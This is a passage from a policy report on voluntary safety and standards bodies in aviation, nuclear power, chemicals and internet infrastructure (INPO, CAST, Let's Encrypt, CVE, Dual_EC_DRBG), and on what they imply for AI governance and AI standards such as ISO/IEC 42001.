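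CAST's analysts calculated the 73 per cent by applying their estimates of each project's effect to past accidents. The 83 per cent is the actual fall in the risk of dying on an airliner, whatever the cause. Neither quite matches the FAA's target, which was for the number of fatal accidents per flight hour.

The FAA's more cautious attribution is right. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), no aircraft with a working terrain-warning system had by then ever flown into the ground under control, so the engineers who developed that equipment, the airlines that installed it and the regulators who came to require it deserve part of the credit. CAST also began after an unusually bad thirty months, so some improvement was likely anyway, although the ten-year baseline makes this less of a concern. The 80 per cent target was also very demanding. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that the problems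 CAST was tackling accounted for just over three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents in 1988–1997, so even solving all of them might have left the industry short of the target.

CAST's contribution is easier to see in its later work on the same warning system. Airline data showed that the system sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and that pilots were learning to ignore it. CAST developed two measures to reduce false warnings, and pilots then reported fewer of them. A regulator that had only required the equipment might have considered the problem solved.

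Airlines could in principle ignore CAST's recommendations, but doing so would attract the FAA's attention. By March 2018 every scheduled US airline had to have a formal system for managing safety risks. FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and they may watch it more closely if it has not.

### An INPO evaluation, step by step

In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation based in Atlanta.

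*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, contains the best short description of INPO's work. It considers whether oil companies should copy INPO, which then had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. Utilities paid according to the number of reactors they owned, an average of slightly less than $1 million for each of the country's 104. INPO could match industry salaries, so it could recruit people who knew as much as those they were evaluating, which government inspectorates often find difficult.

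INPO evaluated each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other companies who joined for that visit only. The team spent two weeks analysing the site's data and two weeks on site, watching people at work and operators in a simulator. It then took a week or two to write and review its report. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

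The team reported its findings to the utility's management, and the plant had to reply with a plan for fixing the problems. INPO shared useful lessons with the whole industry without naming the site. It also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 40 per cent received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent received a 3 or 4.

At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and read out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade in front of the others, who might offer to lend staff because they ran reactors under the same public scrutiny. At dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants that had received a 1. Michael Morris, who headed American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

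INPO did not publish the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see them and charged less to insure sites with good ones. No utility ever tried to leave INPO. One that left would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backed this up with its own inspections and the power to close a plant. INPO met with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

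### Peach Bottom

Claims Journal concluded that INPO works because of peer review and the involvement of chief executives rather than federal authority or penalties. The most famous demonstration of INPO's power, at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, fits that conclusion poorly.

The details come from a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. Austin (1988), a company executive, forwarded it to the NRC. INPO's evaluators noticed declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They came back early, in December 1985, and gave Peach Bottom a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent a team to check on progress and met him privately. The next evaluation, in October 1986, raised the grade to a 4.

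Philadelphia Electric had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The operators resented them. When the engineers' complaints to management about what they saw had no effect, they went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office received information on 24 March 1987 that operators were sleeping on duty. A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running.

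INPO saw the company's own interviews only after Pate had argued with a reluctant executive, and they were even worse. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights, and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate's chronology does not support the claim in *Changing Business as Usual* that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's shutdown order. INPO had diagnosed the trouble more than two years earlier, but the NRC acted on a report from the contractors. A grade of 5 did not trigger a shutdown at Peach Bottom, where Philadelphia Electric was still running a reactor fifteen months after the evaluation that earned it that grade. The chapter states that a 5 does trigger one, which may have been true by 2010.

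INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It convened a panel of executives from other utilities, who criticised the company's recovery plan for blaming the operators but not head office. Pate told the board that reshuffling the same managers would change little. He asked the company to send his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, all of which could hurt the company. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

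The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, a record at the time, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The shutdown cost far more. When the NRC allowed a restart, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's total bill at about $250 million, including replacement power, plant modifications and its share of the fine. Other chief executives had pressed the company privately for two years without success while the plant was earning money. Their pressure began to work when the owner could not reopen without satisfying its critics.

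The problem later recurred at Peach Bottom, this time among security officers. In 2008 the NRC issued a finding against the plant because they had been sleeping on duty. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, argued that managers had again known about the practice and tolerated it.

### Hostages of each other

American nuclear plants became much more reliable in INPO's first three decades. They had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and their collective radiation accident rate fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Sites that INPO would once have given a 5 also disappeared, but this is weaker evidence than the physical measurements because INPO awards the grades itself.

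INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the NRC, which supervised the same plants. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent emergency shutdowns, because they earned more from a reactor that ran without interruption. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. The record of Peach Bottom shows that INPO's evaluators could recognise a dangerous plant well before it closed, and the data are consistent with a large effect. However, this evidence does not establish how much less safe the industry would have been without INPO.

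Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which *Changing Business as Usual* quotes, gives the best-known explanation of why nuclear utilities agreed to be graded in front of one another. Rees found that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". After the accident, utilities understood that a badly run plant anywhere threatened every other owner, because voters and regulators would blame nuclear power in general. The American industry barely expanded for the next thirty years.

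Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an accident would cost the utility responsible 100, and would cost each of the 25 others 40 through tighter rules and lost public support. One utility could spend 2 on a measure that makes an accident there one percentage point less likely. The measure saves that utility only an expected 1, so it has no financial reason to act alone. But it saves the other 25 an expected 10 in total. They have a strong interest in making the utility spend the money, and would gain even if they paid for the measure themselves.

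An accident at one company's plant would hurt all the companies, so they have a reason to police each other. But each is still tempted to skimp on safety, like the two developers in the safety test example. INPO dealt with that temptation by finding out which plants were dangerous and telling the people who could do something about it.

### Responsible Care

One company's accident affected the whole chemical industry in December 1984, when a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian manufacturers launched a voluntary programme called Responsible Care the following year. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) recounts that the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme in 1989. Members promised to improve their health, safety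 and environmental performance, and each paid for its own improvements.

Nash compared environmental codes across American trade associations and found that associations took on this role only where the public saw an industry as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. Chemical companies hoped the programme would repair their reputation. But a member could share in the improved reputation without doing much to earn it, and the association did not send inspectors to check.

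Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in an influential paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox described a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, with adjustments for plant size and product type. Members of the programme were reducing their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, even when a powerful association backs it.

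Lenox has since distinguished three ways such a programme can fail. Companies with poor records may be the keenest to join, because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Members may make less effort once they have the label. Other companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining. Either of the first two would produce a group of members that lagged behind.

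Later research compared air pollution intensity, weighted by toxicity, at participants' plants and at those of non-participating companies. It again found no advantage for participants, either on average or within various subgroups. Across all plants, this measure was falling by about 6 per cent a year. In several versions of the analysis, participants' plants raised theirs by 7 to 9 per cent relative to the others, which is more than the average decline in a year.

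These results may be skewed because American plants report their own toxic releases, so members that kept more honest records would look dirtier than they were. More importantly, a plant's routine emissions are a poor guide to its chance of a catastrophic accident like the leak at Bhopal. A company could have installed better safety valves without cutting its emissions. The studies show that Responsible Care failed to speed up pollution control, which was one of its promises.

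These results also come from years when the programme had no independent checks. The American association later made certification by outside auditors compulsory, and the earlier results cannot show whether that helped. Certification would deal with members that exaggerate their efforts, but it would do less about companies that never join. It would also need to carry a penalty to make a member that fails the audit change its behaviour.

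### Why INPO did better

*Changing Business as Usual* gives a more favourable account of Responsible Care than King and Lenox do. It notes that the American association can expel members, and cites research attributing the programme's success mainly to informal pressure from leading executives at industry meetings. INPO relied on the same kind of pressure, but the nuclear executives at its meetings had just heard an independent grade for every plant, whereas a chemical executive would have had to guess which other members were falling behind.

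INPO's members also had much more to lose than chemical companies did. A chemical company expelled from its trade association loses some reputation and a seat at a few meetings, but it can continue to sell its products. A nuclear utility that defied INPO risked its insurance, and INPO could report what it knew to a regulator that could close the plant. INPO's membership was also universal. Its 26 companies ran a small number of reactor designs at fixed sites, so INPO could send experienced people to every site and compare similar plants. Chemical companies are far more numerous and make thousands of different products.

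Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but the commission described a third case that helps. American electric utilities, including some of the kind that supported INPO, had also opposed federal rules on the toxic ash from burning coal. They offered a voluntary action plan instead, and the US Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash over the surrounding land and rivers. The utilities knew how to police themselves, but they had no body like INPO to inspect the ash dams and no regulator like the NRC to back it up.

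The commission drew a similar lesson from finance. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and four years later its chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". In both cases self-regulation replaced government oversight, whereas INPO's self-regulation supplemented it.

### Whether the nuclear and aviation models suit AI

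Simpson, Ortega and Trager make the fullest case for applying this history to AI in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. Their main examples of AI consortia are the Frontier Model Forum and a group convened by the US AI Safety Institute. They think voluntary initiatives can apply developers' expertise and resources to new risks without placing an excessive burden on developers.

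This is a reasonable lesson from INPO and CAST. But Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety, so their sample cannot show how often such consortia fail. It should also include Responsible Care and the coal ash plan. The history then supports the narrower claim that voluntary bodies work when someone checks the members and someone else can punish them. RAND examined seven American security compliance regimes, including those for nuclear power and chemicals, and also reports doubts about whether self-regulation would be adequate for AI security, partly because of competitive pressure.

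Competition between developers is the most serious objection to an INPO for AI. In INPO's early years most utilities had a regional monopoly, so an engineer from one utility could inspect another's reactor without learning anything that would win customers. A utility could also often recover the cost of safety work through its customers' bills. AI developers sell to the same customers, and a visiting team from a rival company would see the methods the host most wants to keep secret. Oil regulators raised this worry when they considered copying INPO, and oil executives would also have wanted assurances that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims.

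Supporters of an AI body can reply that developers are hostages too, because a disaster at one would bring public anger and strict rules on all of them. In the invented figures for the utilities, the 25 others lost 40 each after an accident and gained nothing in return, because customers couldn't switch to another reactor. Suppose that rival AI developers would also lose 40 each through stricter rules, but would gain 50 each from customers who left the company responsible. Each rival would gain 10 overall and have no financial reason to help prevent the accident. The reply is persuasive for a catastrophe that turns the public or governments against AI as a whole, but much less so for ordinary failures that send customers to a competitor.

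Airlines have cooperated on safety even though passengers can easily switch between them. CAST's members shared sensitive data under a rule that nobody could pass it on without the owner's consent. A run of crashes had just damaged confidence in flying generally, and a warning about a confusing runway reveals no commercial secrets. An AI body could protect secrets by using permanent staff instead of rivals' employees on its visiting teams, but it would lose some of the peer pressure that made INPO effective.

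It would also have to decide what to inspect. INPO could return to a reactor after two years and find it largely unchanged, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change quickly. The paper also says that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the airworthiness of an aircraft.

Other parts of the nuclear system might be easier to borrow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how some scholars look to nuclear liability law, which can make the operator responsible for an accident and require it to carry insurance. An insurer would then have its own reasons to demand a developer's safety grades, as the utilities' insurer did. Incident reporting modelled on ASRS looks simpler still, since it needs no agreement on how safe is safe enough. But pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA can suspend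 them and promises to hold back if they report. Engineers at AI companies have more to fear from their employer than from any regulator, and a regulator cannot offer to waive a dismissal the way the FAA waives its own penalties.

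## Non-profit infrastructure for the internet, from 1986

A company can connect to the internet without being inspected, whereas a utility with a nuclear reactor had to accept inspections by INPO. The company's equipment only has to exchange data with other equipment in a format that both can process. Many of these formats come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which held its first meeting in January 1986 with 21 attendees.

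### Rough consensus and running code

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, criticise a draft or write a rival one. People take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. When the group's chair judges that a draft is ready, it goes to the whole IETF for comment and then to a steering group of senior engineers for review. If the steering group approves it, the IETF publishes it as a "Request for Comments", or RFC, which is free to read.

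The IETF has no members, so it can't hold a fair vote, because a company could fill the room with its staff. The chair may instead ask the supporters of each option to hum, and listen to which hum is louder. *On Consensus* (Resnick, 2014), the IETF's guide to the practice, treats the hum as the start of a discussion. Suppose a hundred engineers favour a design and five warn that it will fail under heavy traffic. The chair can't declare consensus until the group has considered the warning, though the group may then decide to accept the risk. Nor can a hundred people who object without giving a technical reason stop five who have answered every serious criticism. At ISO, by contrast, a large enough minority can block a text by voting against it.

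This gives the chair a lot of discretion, and the chair often works for a company with an interest in the result. Participants can appeal to the steering group and beyond. Resnick admits that many chairs have little experience leading large groups of volunteers, and that people increasingly leave believing "consensus" has produced a bad compromise.

Working code provides a more objective check. Engineers write software from a draft and test whether it can communicate with software others have written from the same draft. If the two programs fail to connect, the draft may be ambiguous. A specification reaches the IETF's highest grade only after at least two independent implementations have worked together in widespread use. Tests also reveal problems that a committee would not have foreseen. When browser makers tried out drafts of TLS 1.3, the current protocol for encrypting web connections,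 many connections failed because older equipment in office networks blocked anything it did not recognise. The working group made the new protocol's opening messages resemble those of the old one, and published it in 2018 after 28 drafts.

Employers fund most of the work by letting their engineers spend paid time on it. Meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society cover the running costs. The Internet Society is a non-profit that gets most of its income from .org web addresses. Companies fund the work because they need their products to work with everyone else's, and they adopt the resulting standards voluntarily for the same reason. The two image-labelling formats present the same coordination problem.

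The IETF can do much less when adopting a standard brings little immediate benefit. In 1995 it published the first specification of IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, because the old system was going to run out of addresses. But a network that adopted IPv6 early paid for new equipment and still needed the old addresses to reach everyone else. Three decades later, only about half of Google's users were reaching it over IPv6. Encryption had a similar problem. The IETF had standardised encrypted web connections by 2000, but most web pages were still sent unencrypted fifteen years later.

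### How Let's Encrypt made encryption free

A browser encrypts its connection to any web address that begins with "https". It also has to check that the site is genuine, so the site sends it a digital certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to that address.

In 2015 the five largest commercial certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one address, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt*, an account by the people who built the service and some academic colleagues. An administrator also had to generate a key, file a request, prove control of the address, sometimes wait for days and then configure the server. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and the administrator had to repeat the whole process every year or so. About a fifth of certificates expired before their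 owners renewed them.

Two groups set out to fix this in 2012. Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were designing a protocol to issue certificates automatically. Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, were planning a free certificate authority. The groups joined forces in May 2013 and founded the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) to run the certificate authority. They wanted a body with no owners or profit motive so that the public could trust it over the long term. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the technology companies Cisco and Akamai were among the first sponsors. The Linux Foundation, which now also hosts AI projects, helped with administration.

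The founders still needed browsers to trust their certificates. Browsers and operating systems trust only authorities on a built-in list, and old devices may never receive an updated one. ISRG considered buying an authority already on the lists, at an estimated $1 million to $8 million, but never completed a purchase. In October 2014 an established authority, IdenTrust, agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt's certificates, so browsers that trusted IdenTrust would accept them. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. By August 2018 every major browser and operating system maker trusted ISRG directly.

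To get a certificate for a site such as example.org, the owner installs a small program on the server. The program creates an account key and requests a certificate from Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt sends back a random token, and the program places a file containing the token and a fingerprint of the account key at an agreed location on example.org. Let's Encrypt then fetches the file from several points on the internet, so that an attacker who controls one route can't easily fake the answer. A correct file shows that the account holder controls the site. The program then generates a separate pair of keys for the site, keeps the private key on the server and sends the public key to Let's Encrypt, which signs a certificate tying that key to example.org. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

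The exchange can take less than a minute, and Let's Encrypt's staff cannot issue certificates by hand. Certificates lasted 90 days at launch, partly to discourage manual renewal. The IETF adopted the protocol as a standard in 2019, so other authorities could automate in the same way. But the check establishes only who controls an address, so a fraudster who registers an address that looks like a bank's can get a certificate for it. Aas and colleagues list phishing among the problems they had not solved.

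Automation kept the service cheap. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, enough to buy roughly 43,000 one-year certificates at the lowest price among the five big authorities. By September of that year, Let's Encrypt was issuing a million certificates every day, according to Aas (quoted in Willison, 2025, *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*).

### How much of the rise in encryption was Let's Encrypt's doing

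In 2015, between 30 and 45 per cent of the pages that Chrome users loaded came over encrypted connections. In 2019 the range was 72 to 95 per cent, according to Aas and colleagues. ISRG (2019) gives a global rise from 39 per cent to over 80 per cent in the same period. ISRG's later review, *10 years*, starts below 30 per cent, probably because it counts from an earlier date.

Let's Encrypt was one of several causes of the spread of web encryption. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic governments were collecting, and large technology companies encrypted more of their services in response. In 2014 Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of sites, started giving its customers free encryption. In January 2017 Chrome began to mark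 unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

The share of page loads also reflects big websites more than small ones. Google and Facebook account for many page loads and could always afford certificates. By 2019 more than a third of the million most popular sites used Let's Encrypt, but it ranked only fourth among certificate authorities by the number of connections from users of Firefox's test version. Let's Encrypt therefore probably did much more directly to increase the number of encrypted sites than the share of encrypted traffic, and ISRG (2025) doesn't claim all the credit for the spread of encryption.

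The browser warnings and the free certificates also depended on each other. If Chrome had warned visitors about every unencrypted site in 2014, the owner of a village choir's website would have had to pay perhaps $178 and spend an afternoon on confusing work. Once certificates were free, browser makers could press small sites to encrypt without pricing them off the web. To separate the effects of the warnings and the free certificates, researchers would need data on small sites whose hosting companies adopted Let's Encrypt at different times, before and after each warning appeared.

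Later growth in certificates has had much less visible effect. ISRG reported in 2025 that the number of websites Let's Encrypt served had risen from 492 million to 762 million in a year. The global share of encrypted page loads, however, had stayed at around 80 per cent since about 2020. ISRG is right to measure whether it has made the web safer by the share of encrypted connections rather than the number of certificates.

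### Symantec and the browser makers

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in a voluntary consortium, the CA/Browser Forum. The forum can't punish anyone, but each browser maker decides which authorities its browser trusts. An authority that loses this trust has almost nothing left to sell, because visitors to its customers' sites see a full-page warning. Increment, a software engineering magazine, notes that browsers and operating systems have sometimes stopped trusting entire authorities for breaking the rules.

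Symantec was the most important case. It was one of the largest authorities and, at $399 for a basic certificate, the most expensive of the five in the 2015 price comparison. In September 2015 Google discovered that Symantec's Thawte brand had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec blamed internal testing and dismissed the employees involved. Its count of improper test certificates then rose from 23 to more than 2,500, and Google required it to enter every new certificate in publicly searchable logs.

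In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates in the logs. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had let outside partners issue certificates without supervising them properly, and said in March that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading, and said only 127 had been wrongly issued. Symantec was counting certificates with known faults, while Google was counting those that nobody could vouch for because the partners' checks were unreliable. Google had the better argument, because a certificate is meant to spare the user from having to trust an unknown party.

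The browser makers forced Symantec out, but they had to do it gradually because removing such a large authority at once would have broken many honest websites. Google's Chrome rejected the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest of those from its old systems that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in the buyer. Mozilla had planned to finish at the same time as Google, but postponed its last step because more than 1 per cent of the top million sites still used these certificates.

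In terms of the earlier two-developer example, the public logs make detection more likely, and the loss of browser trust is a very large penalty. The forum alone would have been weaker. In 2019 the certificate authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificate lifetimes to about 13 months, but Apple imposed the limit anyway from September 2020, and Google and Mozilla followed. In 2025 the forum agreed, with no votes against, to reduce the maximum to 47 days by 2029.

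This power can create a conflict of interest. Google makes the most popular browser, sponsors Let's Encrypt and has run its own certificate authority since 2017, so it judges its competitors. In the Symantec case, Mozilla had examined the evidence independently and in public, which makes a commercial motive less plausible. A browser maker acting alone and in private would deserve more suspicion.

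### The CVE register and its single funder

Everyone who needs to fix a software security flaw has to know that they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each publicly known flaw a number since 1999. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in a widely used logging program that let attackers take over servers. The finder reports a flaw to one of several hundred approved organisations, often the software's maker, which assigns a number and publishes a short record. Security scanners, suppliers' advisories and government warnings then use that number.

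MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, operates the programme. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency unrelated to the AI centre CAISI, funds it. The US government has always been the programme's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. Software makers take part because their customers expect it, and nobody has a general power to make them. CISA does order federal civilian agencies to fix certain flaws by set dates, and it lists those flaws by CVE number.

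On 15 April 2025, a letter became public in which Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned that the organization's contract to run the CVE program would expire the next day. MITRE would then stop adding new flaws to the CVE register. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes his warning of damage to national databases, security tools and critical infrastructure. That evening, CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*.

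CISA later denied that money had been the problem. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman blamed "a contract administration issue" that CISA had resolved before the contract lapsed. But Barsoum had said that CISA "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going, and CVE board member Pete Allor told CSO Online that the programme used to compete for whatever was left over in CISA's budget (*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, 2026). Either way, a service used worldwide could have stopped because one office failed to finish its paperwork.

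Some board members announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the programme and end its reliance on one government. CISA opposed any such transfer, arguing that private entities put shareholder value ahead of national security. That would be a reasonable objection to a security company running the programme, but a non-profit foundation has no shareholders. Stronger objections would be that the foundation had not yet shown who would pay for it, and that donations from software makers would give them influence over a public list of flaws in their own products.

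In January 2026, the CVE Board heard that the programme's funding would not run out in March (CVE Board, 2026). CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and Allor understood that the programme now had a protected place in CISA's budget. Outsiders can't verify this because the contract is secret. MITRE has refused one board member's repeated requests to see it. The board mostly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

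Congress might make the arrangement more secure. A plan reported in June would write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials later warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The bill was stuck in the Senate in early November. Even with a statute, the United States would remain the sole funder. The EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own system of identifiers, though it still takes part in CVE.

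The register published more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by mid-September, and AI has contributed to the increase (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). The quality of the records is less clear. One expert told Starks that a growing percentage of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software, so a scanner can't match them automatically. Another said that CISA could already measure many of the signs of success its September plan proposes, but doesn't publish the results.

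### Dual_EC_DRBG

People worried that a government might stop funding CVE, whereas in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a government was too involved in a standard.

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, and an attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved methods for generating such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

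The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. Anyone can multiply a point by a number, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator computes s × Q and releases most of the result as its random output. It then computes s × P to get the next secret number. If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q, they can take an output, try the 65,536 or so possibilities for the missing part, and recover s × Q. Multiplying that by d gives s × P, from which they can work out the next secret number and every later output.

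Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not claim that anyone knew d, and nobody outside the NSA could tell whether anyone did. The standard let users generate their own points, but certification favoured the published ones. The method was also much slower than the other three, so there was little reason to choose it, but NIST left it in the standard.

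In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported, from documents Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards and had become the sole editor of the Dual_EC_DRBG standard. In December, Reuters reported that RSA, a security company, had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything. Two years later Juniper Networks found that intruders had tampered with its firewalls, which also used the method. Because the method already had a back door designed for one government, it was easier for the intruders to build their own. Researchers worked out that they had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another, presumably one for which they knew the matching secret.

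NIST advised against using the method within days of the 2013 reports and formally removed it in 2015. An outside panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted written principles for its cryptographic work, including openness and a record of who contributed what. It still consults the NSA, as US law requires.

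NIST's next big project was a set of encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers. It invited proposals from anyone, published them and gave researchers years to attack them. The researchers broke several, including one that had reached the final round, before NIST issued its first three standards in 2024. NIST had already used an open competition to choose its main encryption standard, AES, in 2000, and the scandal made it harder to justify any other approach.

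Trust was slower to recover. The NSA later proposed two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, to ISO. Delegates from several allied countries resisted, some citing Dual_EC_DRBG, and ISO rejected both methods in 2018, although there was no public proof that either contained a back door. This is an awkward precedent for a body that tests AI models with help from intelligence agencies, because outsiders may be unable to check the tests and may come to doubt even the sound ones.

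### Free compliance and the power to exclude

Let's Encrypt made compliance easier most directly, by making certificates free and removing nearly all the work of getting one. The IETF and the CVE programme also made cooperation easier, the first with free specifications and the second with a common set of names for vulnerabilities, but neither can shut out a company that ignores them. The certificate rules, by contrast, depend on browser makers that can exclude a certificate authority from the market. NIST's encryption standards fall in between, because federal agencies must buy products with approved encryption, which gave companies a reason to include whatever NIST approved.

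Let's Encrypt also depended on browser makers. Its certificates would have been useless if browsers had not accepted them, and many site owners might never have bothered to get a free certificate if Chrome had not started warning visitors about unencrypted sites.

A shared facility could similarly cut the cost of testing AI models, but it would not cut the cost of acting on the results. Once a website has its free certificate, encryption costs the owner almost nothing. An AI developer that gets a free safety test may learn that its model is dangerous, and then has to delay a launch or spend months fixing it. A developer that expects such a result may prefer not to take the test.

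## Formal standards for AI, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, set up a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that it grew to 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Its standards define common terms and describe how to look for bias in a system and how a company should manage the risks of AI. As at the IETF, employers pay for much of the work by lending their staff.

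### Cihon's case for starting early

The companies building the most advanced AI took little part in this work at first. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, urged them to join. He worried that countries would compete to attract AI companies by regulating them lightly, and thought international standards could help rival developers trust each other. A committee gives rivals a place to agree on definitions and measurements. A developer that publicly commits to a standard also tells its rivals something about how it works without revealing its methods. Cihon pointed out that modest first agreements have led to stronger ones before. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol, which countries then adopted and enforced.

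In the example of the two developers and the safety test, a standard would define what counts as skipping a test. Without that definition, neither developer could accuse the other of skipping one. But a public commitment reassures a rival only if someone would notice the developer breaking it. Cihon expected other institutions to enforce standards through trade treaties, national laws, government purchasing and market pressure. He also accepted that the market would not spread standards for fundamental research. No customer can demand a certificate for an experiment that a developer runs privately, the way a hospital can for software it buys.

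Cihon wanted action soon because he expected standard-setting for AI to become more contentious, as it had in telecommunications. He recommended that leading developers learn how the committees work, and that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many technology companies among its members, become a liaison to them. The Partnership did so. But chatbots, unlike internet equipment, work without a shared standard, and six years later people involved in standards told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were still largely absent from standard-setting.

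### What an AI management audit covers

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must use a chosen method to assess risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect people and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and the organisation must justify each one it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have managers review the results and correct any failures. An outside certification body can check that the organisation meets these requirements and issue a certificate.

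NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers similar topics but is only guidance, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It has four parts: "govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers identifying what a system is for and whom it might harm, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers responding to the risks. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with about 200 suggested actions. The framework advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system that poses unacceptable risks until they can manage them, but it lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate.

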